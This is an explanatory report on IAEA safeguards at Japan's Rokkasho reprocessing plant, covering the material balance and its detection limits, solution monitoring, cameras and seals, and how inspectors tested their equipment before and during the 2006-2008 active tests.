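# IAEA safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant: active testing, long delay and re-validation

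## The plant, the plutonium and what inspectors must detect

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant is in the village of Rokkasho, in Aomori Prefecture at the northern end of Japan's main island. It is designed to dissolve spent fuel from power reactors and chemically separate the uranium and plutonium from the waste. Construction began in 1993, and the first target for completion was 1997. The plant uses the same technology as the La Hague works in France, and World Nuclear News' *Further two-year delay to Japanese MOX plant* puts its maximum capacity at 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The plant separated plutonium from real spent fuel in test runs between 2006 and 2008, but it has never entered commercial operation.

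Plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs. Japan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are measurements and inspections to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons or unknown uses. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, called Rokkasho the largest safeguards challenge the IAEA had faced. The Agency's main precedents were a German plant at Karlsruhe, which handled about 30 tonnes of fuel a year, and a Japanese plant at Tokai, which handled about 100.

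Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) owns and operates Rokkasho. JNFL's owners are nine nuclear utilities and the other major companies in Japan's nuclear industry, according to *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan set up in 2012 after the Fukushima accident, regulates safety at the plant and runs national safeguards. Before the NRA took over, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency regulated safety and the science ministry handled safeguards. National inspectors work at the site alongside IAEA inspectors. Aomori Prefecture, which hosts the plant, has no part in safeguards, but JNFL answers to its governor whenever the schedule changes.

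### From the storage pool to powder and glass

Spent fuel arrives in heavy casks. Operators unload it under water and store it in pools. The fuel comes as assemblies, which are bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium oxide pellets, and the plutonium that formed in the reactor remains inside the pellets. Each assembly is intensely radioactive and has its own number, so at this stage inspectors can account for the plutonium by counting assemblies.

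That ends at the shear, the machine that cuts the fuel into short pieces. A crane carries each assembly into a shielded cell for cutting, and nitric acid then dissolves the fuel out of the pieces. The empty pieces of tube, called hulls, remain with small amounts of undissolved fuel. The plutonium is now dissolved in a liquid, so its quantity can be known only by measuring it.

The first accurate measurement takes place in the input accountability tank. Instruments bubble air through tubes that dip into the solution, and the pressure needed to do this gives the liquid's depth and density. A calibration made when the tank was new converts depth into volume. Analysts measure the plutonium concentration in a sample and multiply it by the volume to get the amount of plutonium in the batch. Before this measurement, the only figure available is the reactor operator's calculation of what the fuel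 should contain. The two figures seldom agree exactly, which Ehinger and Johnson attribute to poor reactor calculations and weak control of material during cutting and dissolving.

The solution flows from the tank to separation. In tall vessels called pulsed columns, an organic solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid and leaves most of the waste products behind. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium, purify both, and concentrate the plutonium solution in an evaporator. The columns and evaporator run continuously, so nobody can stop the flow to weigh what is inside. JNFL built scale models of both to work out formulas for estimating their contents. A second accountability tank measures the purified plutonium solution on its way out.

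In the conversion building, the plant mixes plutonium and uranium solutions and turns them into mixed uranium-plutonium oxide (MOX) powder. Operators pack the powder into cans, put three cans in each canister and move the canisters to a store. The plutonium is again held in discrete items, but these are far more sensitive than fuel assemblies because they lack the radiation that protected the spent fuel. The remaining uranium leaves as a separate oxide powder in bottles.

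The acid left over from separation holds most of the radioactivity and traces of plutonium. In vitrification, a furnace melts this high-level liquid waste together with glass, and the melt runs into steel canisters. The waste stays under safeguards while it is liquid. Once inspectors have measured a canister and confirmed that its contents are solid glass, they treat the plutonium in it as practically irretrievable and can stop tracking it.

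### How much is too much to lose

IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, the Agency uses 8 kg. The IAEA also has a timeliness goal, which sets how soon inspectors should detect a diversion based on how fast someone could turn the material into a weapon. The period is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium still in spent fuel.

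The 8 kg compares with a flow of 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year when the plant reprocesses its full 800 tonnes of fuel, according to the utilities' estimate quoted in Takubo and von Hippel's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*. This figure must be total plutonium, although Japanese figures sometimes count only the fissile isotopes, which make up roughly two thirds of the plutonium in fuel of this kind. JNFL's provisional operating plan, *六ヶ所再処理施設およびＭＯＸ燃料加工施設 暫定操業計画* (2026), gives a yield of 3.2 tonnes of total plutonium from 400 tonnes of fuel. That scales to 6.4 tonnes at full capacity, though JNFL notes that the yield varies with the type of fuel. If the 6.6 tonnes were only the fissile part, the total would be close to 10 tonnes. The 6.6 tonnes can be compared directly with the 8 kg, which also counts all the isotopes.

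By these figures, a tonne of spent fuel contains a little over 8 kg of plutonium. Each tonne sheared therefore sends about one significant quantity into the plant's pipes, and a full year's operation would send more than 800.

### The material balance

The basic tool for noticing a loss is the material balance, which works like a shop's stocktaking. For a given area of the plant and a given period:

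**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose the process area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 6,600 kg through the input tank, ships out 6,570 kg in powder and waste, and ends the year with 510 kg. The stock figures are invented for this example. That leaves 20 kg unaccounted for, or two and a half significant quantities. The difference might be due to theft, but it might equally be measurement error, because every term in the sum is a measurement and every measurement is slightly wrong.

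Some of the error is random, so it varies between readings and partly cancels over many batches. Systematic error accumulates because it affects every batch in the same direction. If a tank's calibration makes it read slightly high, for example, the total overstatement grows in proportion to the amount of plutonium processed. Plutonium also sits in pipes, pumps and columns where no instrument can measure it directly, so operators have to estimate it.

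In planning for reprocessing plants, the IAEA has long used a round figure of 1% of the yearly flow for overall uncertainty. At 6,600 kg a year, that is 66 kg, or about eight significant quantities. The 20 kg in the example is well within this uncertainty, so an inspector can conclude almost nothing from it.

The loss that inspectors can reliably detect is much larger than 66 kg, because they have to avoid accusing an honest operator. If the 66 kg is one standard deviation and inspectors tolerate a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they can raise an alarm only when the remainder exceeds about 109 kg. A real loss would have to be about 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, the uncertainty on the whole year's balance would have to fall to about 2.4 kg, less than 0.04% of the flow.

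No foreseeable improvement in instruments closes a gap of that size. During commissioning, the IAEA's best equipment at Rokkasho measured the volume of liquid in the most important tanks to within 0.05%, as Ehinger and Johnson record, even though the tanks are behind thick shielding. But if a 0.05% error ran in the same direction on every batch, it would still add up to 3.3 kg of plutonium over a year. Sampling and chemical analysis, which make up the other half of the measurement, add further errors.

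Calculating the plutonium balance monthly instead of yearly would reveal a sudden large theft sooner and more clearly. About 550 kg would pass through in a month of steady running, and 1% of that is 5.5 kg. Monthly balances would help less against slow theft, because removing 0.7 kg a month would add up to a significant quantity in a year without being noticeable in any one balance. Statistical tests on the whole series of balances make slow theft somewhat easier to detect, but systematic errors limit these tests too.

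JNFL expects its first period of operation to yield only about 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel, and 1% of that plutonium is 6 kg, less than one significant quantity. It plans to reach 800 tonnes of fuel only around fiscal year 2032. Accounting will look much stronger in the early years than it can at full capacity, so a good balance from a small campaign is weak evidence of how accounting will perform later.

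### Why the IAEA added cameras, seals and process monitoring

Even perfect measurement would leave an operator two ways to evade detection. The material balance starts from the operator's declarations, so an operator who falsified them could make it come out at zero. An operator could also run undeclared fuel through the plant, and the account of the declared fuel would still balance. Ehinger and Johnson write that the people planning safeguards at Rokkasho always recognised that the available measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity, or the misuse of a plant this large. The planners therefore decided to gather a different kind of evidence, showing that the plant was running as its operator had declared.

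The outline came from LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), an international forum in which more than 50 specialists from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission took part between 1988 and 1992. According to *Nonproliferation Policy and Safeguards R&D Initiatives in Japan* (Naito, 2006), Japan and the IAEA then supplemented traditional accounting with near-real-time accountancy, solution monitoring, wider use of cameras and seals, and automated data collection.

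Near-real-time accountancy means calculating the material balance at short intervals while the plant keeps running. At Rokkasho the sampling system cannot draw from enough vessels at once for a full check at the end of each month, so the IAEA planned smaller checks about every ten days. Solution monitoring continuously tracks the level, density and temperature of liquids in the tanks. When the volume in one tank falls, the volume in the next should rise by the same amount, and inspectors need an explanation for any transfer that matches no declared operation. An instrument too imprecise to detect 8 kg in a year's flow may still detect liquid moving at a time when the declared schedule had no transfers.

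Cameras and seals help maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that material or equipment has not moved or changed since it was last verified. If two independent systems, such as cameras and radiation detectors, monitor the MOX powder store, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of a canister for as long as the record remains unbroken, instead of measuring it again every month. This will be particularly important because, under JNFL's plan, the reprocessing plant would have produced about 2.7 tonnes more plutonium by the time the neighbouring fuel factory first uses any, in fiscal year 2030.

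Most of this equipment does unattended monitoring, recording with no inspector present. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. They say safeguards at Rokkasho rely heavily on such equipment partly because the site is remote and far from Vienna. They still judge well-trained inspectors in the building to be the most valuable resource.

The added measures have a weakness that accounting does not. Inspectors can reweigh an item if they doubt its weight, but they cannot recover what a camera failed to record. They can sometimes compensate by remeasuring what the camera was watching, which works for a canister but hardly at all for the pipework. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, describe inspectors tracing critical pipes and checking the insides of cells just before workers closed them for good.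 They said the biggest challenge of this work was keeping those findings valid and being sure that nobody had changed anything later. The cells are now contaminated, so much of the case for trusting the plant rests on observations that nobody can easily repeat and on instruments that must keep working.

### Completion and start of operation

Japanese officials will consider the plant complete (*shunko*) once JNFL has passed all the required inspections and the NRA has confirmed the results. Operation starts later, when the plant begins to cut up new spent fuel. IPFM's *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) lists completion by the end of March 2027 and the start of cutting in the second half of fiscal year 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). JNFL had planned to use the interval to run solutions and waste left from the earlier tests through the equipment. In its July progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況*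 (2026), the company says it now intends to begin this run before completion.

The March 2027 completion date looks doubtful. JNFL has postponed completion 27 times. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes Aomori's governor in May as certain of another delay, while the government held to the deadline. Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026) reported that by July an official of the national energy agency was telling the governor that completion might be delayed.

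Safeguards work at the plant predates both milestones. IAEA inspectors have had separated plutonium from test runs to monitor there since 2006, although the plant is officially still under construction. The tests are also formally unfinished, and Aomori Prefecture listed them as about 96% done at the end of July 2024. The dates below come mainly from IPFM and from JNFL's slides in Aomori Prefecture's *六ヶ所再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた取組* (2026).

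| Date | Phase or event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Construction begins |
| 1997 | First target for completion |
| 2001 to early 2006 | Staged tests before spent fuel |
| 31 March 2006 | Active test with spent fuel begins |
| 2006 to 2008 | Plant reprocesses spent fuel in the active test |
| 2008 to 2026 | Plant cuts no new spent fuel |
| 2011 | Fukushima Daiichi accident |
| 2013 | New safety standards take effect |
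| 2020 | JNFL obtains its revised licence |
| 2021 to 2026 | NRA reviews the detailed design |
| August 2024 | JNFL moves completion to fiscal year 2026 |

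## Testing the plant and its monitors before spent fuel, 2001 to early 2006

Before JNFL cut any spent fuel, it ran the plant on water and steam, then on chemicals such as nitric acid, and then on depleted uranium. Each material was more hazardous than the last, so workers could find most faults while they could still reach the equipment to repair it. *Current status of active tests at Rokkasho reprocessing plant*, a paper by JNFL engineers, reports that all three trials were over by 22 January 2006. During these years, IAEA inspectors calibrated tanks, connected instruments and compared the building with its drawings. They could do much less with the instruments that detect plutonium by its radiation, because the process lines contained no plutonium.

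### Water tests and tank calibration

JNFL treated the water test as the last stage of construction and used it to check that each piece of equipment worked. Tank calibration also needs no radioactive liquid, so inspectors could do it long before any fuel reached the process.

Air leaving a dip tube has to push against the weight of the liquid above the tube's open end, so:

**pressure = density × gravity × depth**

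If two tubes end at different heights, the difference between their pressures gives the density, which is then used to calculate the depth. The older plant at Tokai uses the same principle, with precision pressure gauges that an inspector can authenticate, according to JAEA's *Contributions to Safeguards and Further Efficiency*.

Pipes and other fittings take up room inside the tank, so depth alone does not give the volume of liquid. A team calibrates the tank by filling it in steps from a prover vessel, a container of accurately known volume, and recording the pressure after each step. The resulting curve depends on the shape of the tank, so it also works for denser liquids such as plutonium solution, after corrections for density and temperature. Small errors matter. In a straight-sided tank holding 3 metres of liquid, the 0.05% accuracy of the IAEA's best instruments corresponds to a depth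 of 1.5 millimetres.

JNFL's control system would monitor hundreds of vessels, of which slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards, according to Ehinger and Johnson. For the least important of these, IAEA inspectors took JNFL's calibration data and fitted their own equations. For more important vessels they watched at least one filling and recorded the data independently, and for the most important they watched three fillings. The work was slow and needed a lot of people, and any error or falsification in JNFL's data for the least important vessels would still carry over into the IAEA's equations.

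A major flaw in the input accountability tank came to light only during cold commissioning, the trials before spent fuel, although Japan had already built an exact copy of the tank at a demonstration facility. Sheaths kept the tank's dip tubes steady during mixing, but air from the tubes collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. If nobody had noticed, the fault could have put a systematic error into the measurement of every batch. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took much time and money. After the first spent fuel, the same repair would have meant cutting metal by remote control in an intensely radioactive cell.

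### Chemical tests, signals and authentication

JNFL ran a chemical test to verify how each unit performed with nitric acid and other process chemicals. The test began in September 2002, according to *Active Tests at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, and ended in December 2003, according to a slightly earlier article, *Rokkasho*. Both appeared in Nuke Info Tokyo, the newsletter of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against reprocessing.

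Moving harmless liquid between tanks tests much of the monitoring chain. In the 12 most important vessels, the IAEA connected its own pressure instruments directly to the dip tubes. In 80 others, it relied mainly on JNFL's sensors, splitting each signal and sending a copy through a cabinet in the same building to the inspectors' computer, which runs the solution-monitoring software. A transfer of acid is enough to show whether a cable leads to the right sensor and whether the readings from the two tanks agree.

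Testing a monitor cannot show that nobody has tampered with its signal. The IAEA shares most of its systems with Japanese inspectors, and some with JNFL, to save money and space. An operator able to alter a shared signal could make a false declaration look true. An operator who saw the IAEA's result early could also adjust its declaration to match. Inspectors therefore need authentication, which is evidence that data came from the stated instrument and was not changed or replaced on the way. They get this from encryption, cable testers, comparisons between neighbouring tanks and sealed enclosures that reveal tampering.

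Most of the shared systems were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The IAEA could not justify this expense for a system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, so it dropped its plan to share that system. The LASCAR forum had recommended sharing, but after the experience at Rokkasho, Ehinger and Johnson advise separate equipment for each party wherever possible.

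The IAEA began developing the inspectors' central data system much too late, so both the format of JNFL's declarations and the method of sending them had to change, at considerable cost.

Sampling needed its own safeguards against substitution. JNFL's automatic system draws liquid at 23 sampling benches and sends it to the laboratory in small containers through air-driven tubes at about 20 metres per second. The IAEA placed its own detectors along the tubes to track and time each inspection sample. Inspectors can rehearse these steps without plutonium. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan and the IAEA began jointly operating the on-site safeguards laboratory in 2005, so it was running before the first spent fuel went through the plant.

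### Depleted uranium tests and camera coverage

Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed most of the fissile isotope. It behaves chemically like the uranium in spent fuel but is only weakly radioactive, so JNFL could use it to test the shear and the dissolver. JNFL announced the start of this trial on 21 December 2004, although only preparatory work was under way. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Uranium trials begin at Rokkasho* lists 26 tonnes of uranium powder and 27 tonnes of dummy fuel rods.

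Because the schedule was tight, JNFL planned to test one building and one process at a time, using many temporary pipes that it would remove afterwards. Good results therefore gave little evidence of how the plant would run as one continuous line, and the solution-monitoring software probably had few chances to follow material from one end to the other. The temporary pipes also departed from the final design, which inspectors were trying to verify. In November 2005, about two months before the trial ended, The Japan Times' *Rokkasho drawing proliferation flak* (2005) reported that JNFL was still preparing more uranium tests.

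Four monitoring units reach through the cell walls around the shear. Each combines a digital camera, a neutron detector and an ionisation chamber, which measures radiation intensity. Each line also has a radiation-hardened camera inside the cell. Dummy fuel works reasonably well for testing what the cameras can see, including whether the crane or another machine blocks the view. But it has never been in a reactor, so it emits too little radiation to test the detectors well. Inspectors can place a sealed radioactive source near a detector to check that it responds, but this does not reproduce the radiation around a spent fuel assembly.

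Inspectors could test their equipment better at the storage pools, because these already held spent fuel before the active test began. Twelve cameras watch the pools from above, and six underwater cameras watch the unloading bays. Detectors in the unloading canals record neutrons and gamma rays and show which way an assembly is moving. They can also distinguish fuel from used metal parts, which give off gamma rays but no neutrons.

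### What only spent fuel could test

Much of the monitoring equipment does not detect plutonium directly. It counts neutrons from curium-244, an element that forms in reactor fuel and stays with the waste. Inspectors convert the result using a ratio from a laboratory sample:

**plutonium in the item = curium in the item × (plutonium ÷ curium in the sample)**

In an invented example, detectors indicate 10 milligrams of curium in a drum of empty fuel tubes, and a sample of dissolved fuel contains 300 times as much plutonium as curium, so the drum is estimated to hold about 3 grams of plutonium. This estimate assumes that the undissolved material in the drum has the same plutonium-to-curium ratio as the sample, which specialists working on the Tokai plant were still debating. If the drum's true ratio were 20% lower, the estimate would be 25% too high. The uranium test could not help settle the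 question because depleted uranium contains no curium.

| What inspectors measure | Method | Missing before spent fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Drums of empty fuel tubes | Curium neutrons and a sample ratio | Curium and dissolved spent fuel |
| Canisters of waste glass | Curium neutrons, with a check that the contents are not liquid | Glass containing real waste |
| Crates of low-level waste | Curium neutrons and a ratio for each building | Waste from real operation |
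| Sealed boxes on the powder line | 142 neutron detectors | Known amounts of plutonium |
| Canisters of MOX powder | Neutrons that arrive together, and gamma rays | Powder with a real mixture of isotopes |

The last two rows depend on plutonium itself. Its isotopes emit neutrons at very different rates, so the same neutron count can correspond to different masses. To interpret the count, inspectors need to know the isotopic mixture, which varies with the reactor and how long the fuel spent in it.

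Cold trials also provide little information about what stays behind in the equipment. JNFL's scale models helped estimate how much remains in the columns and the plutonium evaporator, but Johnson and Ehinger note that the amount left in piping is harder to determine. Spent fuel adds fine solids that do not dissolve. At the Karlsruhe plant in Germany, the IAEA had learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysis, so the plutonium in undissolved particles went unmeasured. The IAEA also wanted to check JNFL's account of the process by tracking neptunium, another element that forms in reactors, but this too had to wait for spent fuel.

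### Losing access to the cells

Once dissolved spent fuel enters a process cell, people can no longer work inside, which makes it harder to recheck a tank that inspectors have already calibrated. The calibration teams had often set up their prover vessels inside the cell and added liquid directly to the tank. Later checks have to send liquid from accessible corridors through pipes that the first team may not have used, and some of it will stay in those pipes. For a 10-cubic-metre tank, 0.05% is only 5 litres, so uncertainty about how much a long pipe retains can spoil the measurement. If the new calibration curve differs from the old one, inspectors have to work out whether the tank has changed or only the method. Ehinger and Johnson recommend installing permanent calibration equipment and using it from the first calibration.

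Inspectors also could not verify every feature of the pipework, so they checked some completely and others only by small random samples, depending on their importance. They recorded what they had seen with a laser scanner that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed at the request of the IAEA's Rokkasho team. It maps the pipes and structures in a cell in three dimensions, and a second scan can reveal any later change. But in August 2010 Johnson and Ehinger still listed adapting the scanner for contaminated areas as work to be done, so inspectors could not yet repeat the scan in the cells that were hardest to check by other means.

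Experience at Tokai had already shown how hard it is to add equipment late. Ehinger and Johnson describe installing data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible, and report that an unattended sampling system for Tokai proved too intrusive and expensive to add. For Rokkasho, disposal estimates in circulation in 2004 give a rough idea of how contamination raises costs. Nuke Info Tokyo put the cost of disposing of the plant at 0.45 trillion yen once the uranium test had begun and 1.55 trillion yen once the plant had operated. These figures cover dismantling and disposal, not modifying equipment, but much of the difficulty is the same.

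### What was ready on 31 March 2006

For the active test, JNFL needed the central government's approval, the consent of Aomori's governor, and a safety agreement with the prefecture and the village. It began the test less than ten weeks after finishing the uranium test. The newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo objected that the government had approved the plan before the report on the uranium test was complete, although the Nuclear Safety Commission's policy was to confirm the results of each stage before the next began. On 31 March, the last day of the fiscal year, JNFL only moved one assembly from its rack to a position in front of the shear, but according to the newsletter this entitled it to 52.9 billion yen in reprocessing payments for that year. The payment is a plausible reason for haste, but not evidence that anyone skipped a technical check.

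The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL had to agree on a safeguards approach and share the cost. The IAEA's project team had grown to about 35 people by the end and had had five leaders since 1991. JNFL paid for an expert to work with the team in Vienna. Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL*, credit close collaboration for the eventual agreement, though they worked for the organisations that took part. National inspectors had a centre at the site from December 2003, and the IAEA began continuous inspection in March 2006.

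Some of the monitoring equipment could not be finished before spent fuel entered the plant. Plutonium reaches the powder line only after the shear, the dissolver and the separation columns have all worked, so the instruments there had to be tested on the first plutonium the plant produced. Ehinger and Johnson give no acceptance date for each system, but they place the calibration of the powder-line detectors, and the work on ratios for waste crates, after the arrival of spent fuel. *Results of Active Test of Uranium-Plutonium Co-denitration Facility at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* likewise describes the calibration of radiation-based instruments on the powder line during the active test. Until these instruments were calibrated, inspectors had to rely more on laboratory samples, tank volumes and their own presence. The programme of an October 2006 symposium, published by the IAEA (2006), still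 lists a staff talk on Rokkasho "moving from safeguards project to safeguards operations".

### A start date always one or two years away

Nuke Info Tokyo's *The Rokkasho Site* gave July 2005 as the earliest start of commercial operation. During the trials, the expected start moved to July 2006 and then to August 2007. At an October 2006 symposium, a JNFL director still gave 2007 as the goal for full-scale operation, according to the IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2007). By the last years of the trials, each new date was close enough that nobody had to plan for a long delay.

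This probably influenced the choice of equipment more through what planners left out than through any explicit decision. The IAEA's tank-monitoring system included ordinary computers and industrial controllers, which made sense for a plant about to start, where staff would maintain and replace parts as they wore out. Ehinger and Johnson's maintenance advice, drawn from Rokkasho, covers remote diagnosis, preventive work and on-site spare modules. It does not cover how to keep instruments trustworthy through years without normal operation, although the plant had already stopped cutting fuel when they wrote in late 2009.

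Nuke Info Tokyo read the November 2004 plan of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission as assuming that the plant would start in July 2006 and run at full capacity for 20 years, until July 2026.

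## How IAEA monitoring worked during the active tests, 2006 to 2008

JNFL planned to put 430 tonnes of spent fuel through the plant in five steps over about 17 months. It would start with less radioactive fuel, which had cooled for many years and had low burn-up (it had produced relatively little energy per tonne). JNFL would check individual machines in steps 1 to 3, then run the plant continuously on more typical fuel in steps 4 and 5 to find out whether it could handle 800 tonnes a year. Nuke Info Tokyo published the planned amounts of fuel from pressurised-water reactors (PWR) and boiling-water reactors (BWR).

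| Step | Dates | Planned fuel | New in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 March to 26 June 2006 | 30 tonnes PWR | Cutting and dissolving spent fuel |
| 2 | 12 August to 6 December 2006 | 50 tonnes PWR, 10 tonnes BWR | Separation tests and the first MOX powder |
| 3 | 29 January to April 2007 | 20 tonnes PWR, 50 tonnes BWR | BWR fuel in quantity |
| 4 | 31 August 2007 to early 2008 | 110 tonnes PWR | Typical burn-up and the first glass with real waste |
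| 5 | From early 2008 | 160 tonnes BWR | BWR fuel under near-commercial conditions |

JNFL had processed about 425 tonnes of fuel by the time it stopped cutting fuel in 2008. The Japanese government publishes plutonium figures by calendar year rather than by test step. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Situation of Separated Plutonium Management in Japan* (2007) puts the stock at 737 kg at the end of 2006, when steps 1 and 2 were over. The plant separated another 1,880 kg in 2007 and 997 kg in 2008, for a total of about 3.6 tonnes. That is 8.5 kg per tonne of fuel, close to the 8.2 kg per tonne from the first 90 tonnes, so the fuel and plutonium totals are consistent.

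The IAEA's trial of its monitors around the shear began with spent fuel in spring 2006, and the trial of those on the powder line began that November. The instruments for waste canisters had the shortest trial because JNFL first poured glass containing real waste on 5 November 2007, according to World Nuclear News' *Vitrification line tested for Japanese waste*.

### Cutting and dissolving a fuel assembly

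In step 2 JNFL cut 109 PWR assemblies, which together held 50 tonnes of fuel. At the average yield, each contained a little under 4 kg of plutonium, or about half a significant quantity. The smaller BWR assemblies contained about 1.4 kg each.

When the crane brought an assembly into the cell and tilted it towards the shear, monitoring units in the cell walls recorded its radiation and photographed it. The units worked unattended, so inspectors had a record of every assembly rather than a sample. To read the assembly's number, however, inspectors depended on two JNFL-owned cameras per line, which Ehinger and Johnson describe as unauthenticated. Inspectors therefore had better evidence that spent fuel had entered the shear than of which assembly it was. The number links the assembly to the reactor's records, which show how much plutonium it should contain.

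Cutting also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that builds up inside the fuel. On 18 August 2006, the day JNFL began cutting for step 2, a monitoring station about 4 km from the plant measured 3,000 becquerels per cubic metre for an hour. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Step 3 of Active Tests Begins at Rokkasho* reports that readings there had previously stayed below the detectable minimum of 2,000. The station was built to protect residents rather than for safeguards, but its reading shows that gas from cutting can be detected outside the plant. The signal was faint, so a station like this would probably not detect the cutting of a few undeclared assemblies.

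When the dissolved fuel reached the input accountability tank, the IAEA's gauges measured its volume. Separate instruments checked the flow of air through the dip tubes, because a blocked or leaking tube would give a false depth reading. Only the input and output accountability tanks had this extra check.

Inspectors also needed a sample of the solution. They gave JNFL a schedule and loaded a feeding machine with a container holding a plastic vial with the air pumped out. On JNFL's command, the machine sent the container through air-driven tubes to the sampling bench. There a needle pierced the vial's seal, the vacuum drew in the solution, and the container returned to the inspectors' laboratory. Records from the inspectors' detectors along the tubes would show if a container arrived late or went first to JNFL's laboratory.

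The on-site laboratory then measured the plutonium concentration. Ehinger and Johnson rate its results as equal in quality to those from the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna. The on-site laboratory could also work with larger amounts of solution, because only small dried samples were sent to Austria.

At Tokai, the IAEA had found that the gap between the measured plutonium and the reactor operator's figure followed a pattern for each type of reactor. It had therefore begun comparing the reprocessing plant's measurements with the fuel manufacturer's data instead of the reactor operator's figures. Ehinger and Johnson include this method among the measures for Rokkasho. It helps inspectors tell a recurring calculation error from a real loss during cutting.

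*Active test of head-end facility at Rokkasho reprocessing plant* (2007), by JNFL engineers, reports that plutonium and uranium concentrations in the dissolved fuel were as expected in steps 1 to 3. This result is reassuring about the process but gives little information about the accuracy of the measurements. "As expected" could cover a deviation of several per cent, and 1% of the plutonium in those 160 tonnes would be about 13 kg.

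### Following the solution from tank to tank

Inspectors used the solution-monitoring software to follow the liquid after it left the input tank. The software divides the pressure, temperature and neutron signals from 92 vessels into events such as filling, mixing, sampling and emptying. It compares each event with a stored example of the normal signals for that operation and raises an alarm if the two differ. It also compares the volumes sent and received in each transfer.

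Suppose a tank loses 500 litres in a transfer and the receiving tank gains 495. The missing 5 litres might still be in the pipe. If the same gap appears in every transfer, inspectors can attribute it to the pipework, but a sudden gap of 20 litres would need an explanation. The software can detect an unusual transfer only if it has data from routine ones for comparison.

Inspectors could not tell from volume alone whether somebody had replaced plutonium solution with acid. Density helped, since a solution with less metal in it is lighter, but they needed samples to be sure. They took these from a few vessels at the ten-day checks. Once a month, JNFL also declared its whole inventory at a cut-off time agreed with the inspectors. They chose a time when most of the plutonium was in calibrated tanks and as little as possible was in columns and pipes. This made the inventory more accurate, but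 JNFL knew in advance when the check would be. The continuous record from the tanks was the main protection against someone moving material just before or after it.

Inspectors could also begin the neptunium checks, which required spent fuel. JNFL declared how much neptunium should leave with each product and waste stream, and inspectors compared samples with that declaration. If JNFL had changed the chemistry to recover neptunium, or had run the separation differently from its declaration, the neptunium would probably have ended up in the wrong stream. Johnson and Ehinger call this method flow-sheet verification and consider it useful enough to extend to other elements.

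Plutonium can also leave unnoticed in the waste if the separation works badly. JNFL checked for this in steps 2 and 3, and *Active test of separation facility at Rokkasho reprocessing plant* (2007) reports that no more plutonium than expected leaked into the acid waste and used solvent.

### Weighing and counting the powder

JNFL began collecting mixed oxide powder on 2 November 2006 and reported on 16 November that it had sealed the powder in a canister and sent it to a secure store, according to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese mixed oxide powder produced*. JNFL had made 212 kg of powder by the end of step 2.

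The powder line runs through sealed glove boxes, which workers reach into through gloves fixed in the wall. Powder sticks to surfaces and collects in corners, so inspectors cannot tell how much is still inside by weighing what comes out. They estimate it with 142 neutron detectors on the boxes. Each detector also picks up neutrons from neighbouring boxes, so a computer has to work out the most likely distribution of plutonium along the whole line, using the isotopic mixture of the solution that fed the line. Inspectors could then follow the powder continuously, take a quick inventory every month, and check once a year how much remained after cleaning.

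Each canister went through a more accurate measurement on its way to the store:

1. A precision scale weighed the canister empty and a camera read its number.
2. JNFL loaded three cans of powder, and the same scale weighed the canister again. Its error was less than 0.042%, which is about 4 grams in 10 kg.
3. Two rings of neutron detectors counted neutrons that arrived together, which come mostly from plutonium nuclei splitting on their own.
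4. Three gamma-ray detectors, one facing each can, checked the mixture of isotopes that JNFL had declared.

The weight is the most precise of these figures, but a can filled with uranium oxide would weigh almost the same. The neutron count shows that plutonium is present and roughly how much. Moisture in the powder slows neutrons and distorts the count. The two rings contain different amounts of neutron-slowing material, so the difference between their readings can be used to correct for the moisture.

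Neutron detectors and eight cameras then tracked the canister along the corridor. In the store, two cameras overlooked the pits where the canisters stood, and another read the canister's number as the transfer cart unloaded. Detectors covered the hatch, the unloading point and the staff door. The back door had a metal seal.

By the end of 2008, 3,329 kg of the plutonium was in this store and only 276 kg was still in solution or elsewhere in the process. Two years earlier, 640 kg had been in the process and 97 kg in powder. By 2008, monitoring the plant mainly meant watching sealed containers, which inspectors can do far more reliably than measuring a flow of plutonium.

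### Measuring the plutonium in the waste

Three neutron counters on each of two lines measured the curium in the drums of empty fuel tubes, and inspectors used the plutonium-to-curium ratio to calculate the plutonium. JNFL measured the same drums with an active method, exposing them to neutrons and detecting the resulting fissions. This method responds to uranium and plutonium but not to curium, so an error in the ratio would affect the inspectors' result but not JNFL's. Comparing the two results was a useful check on the ratio. Cameras and detectors tracked each drum from filling to storage.

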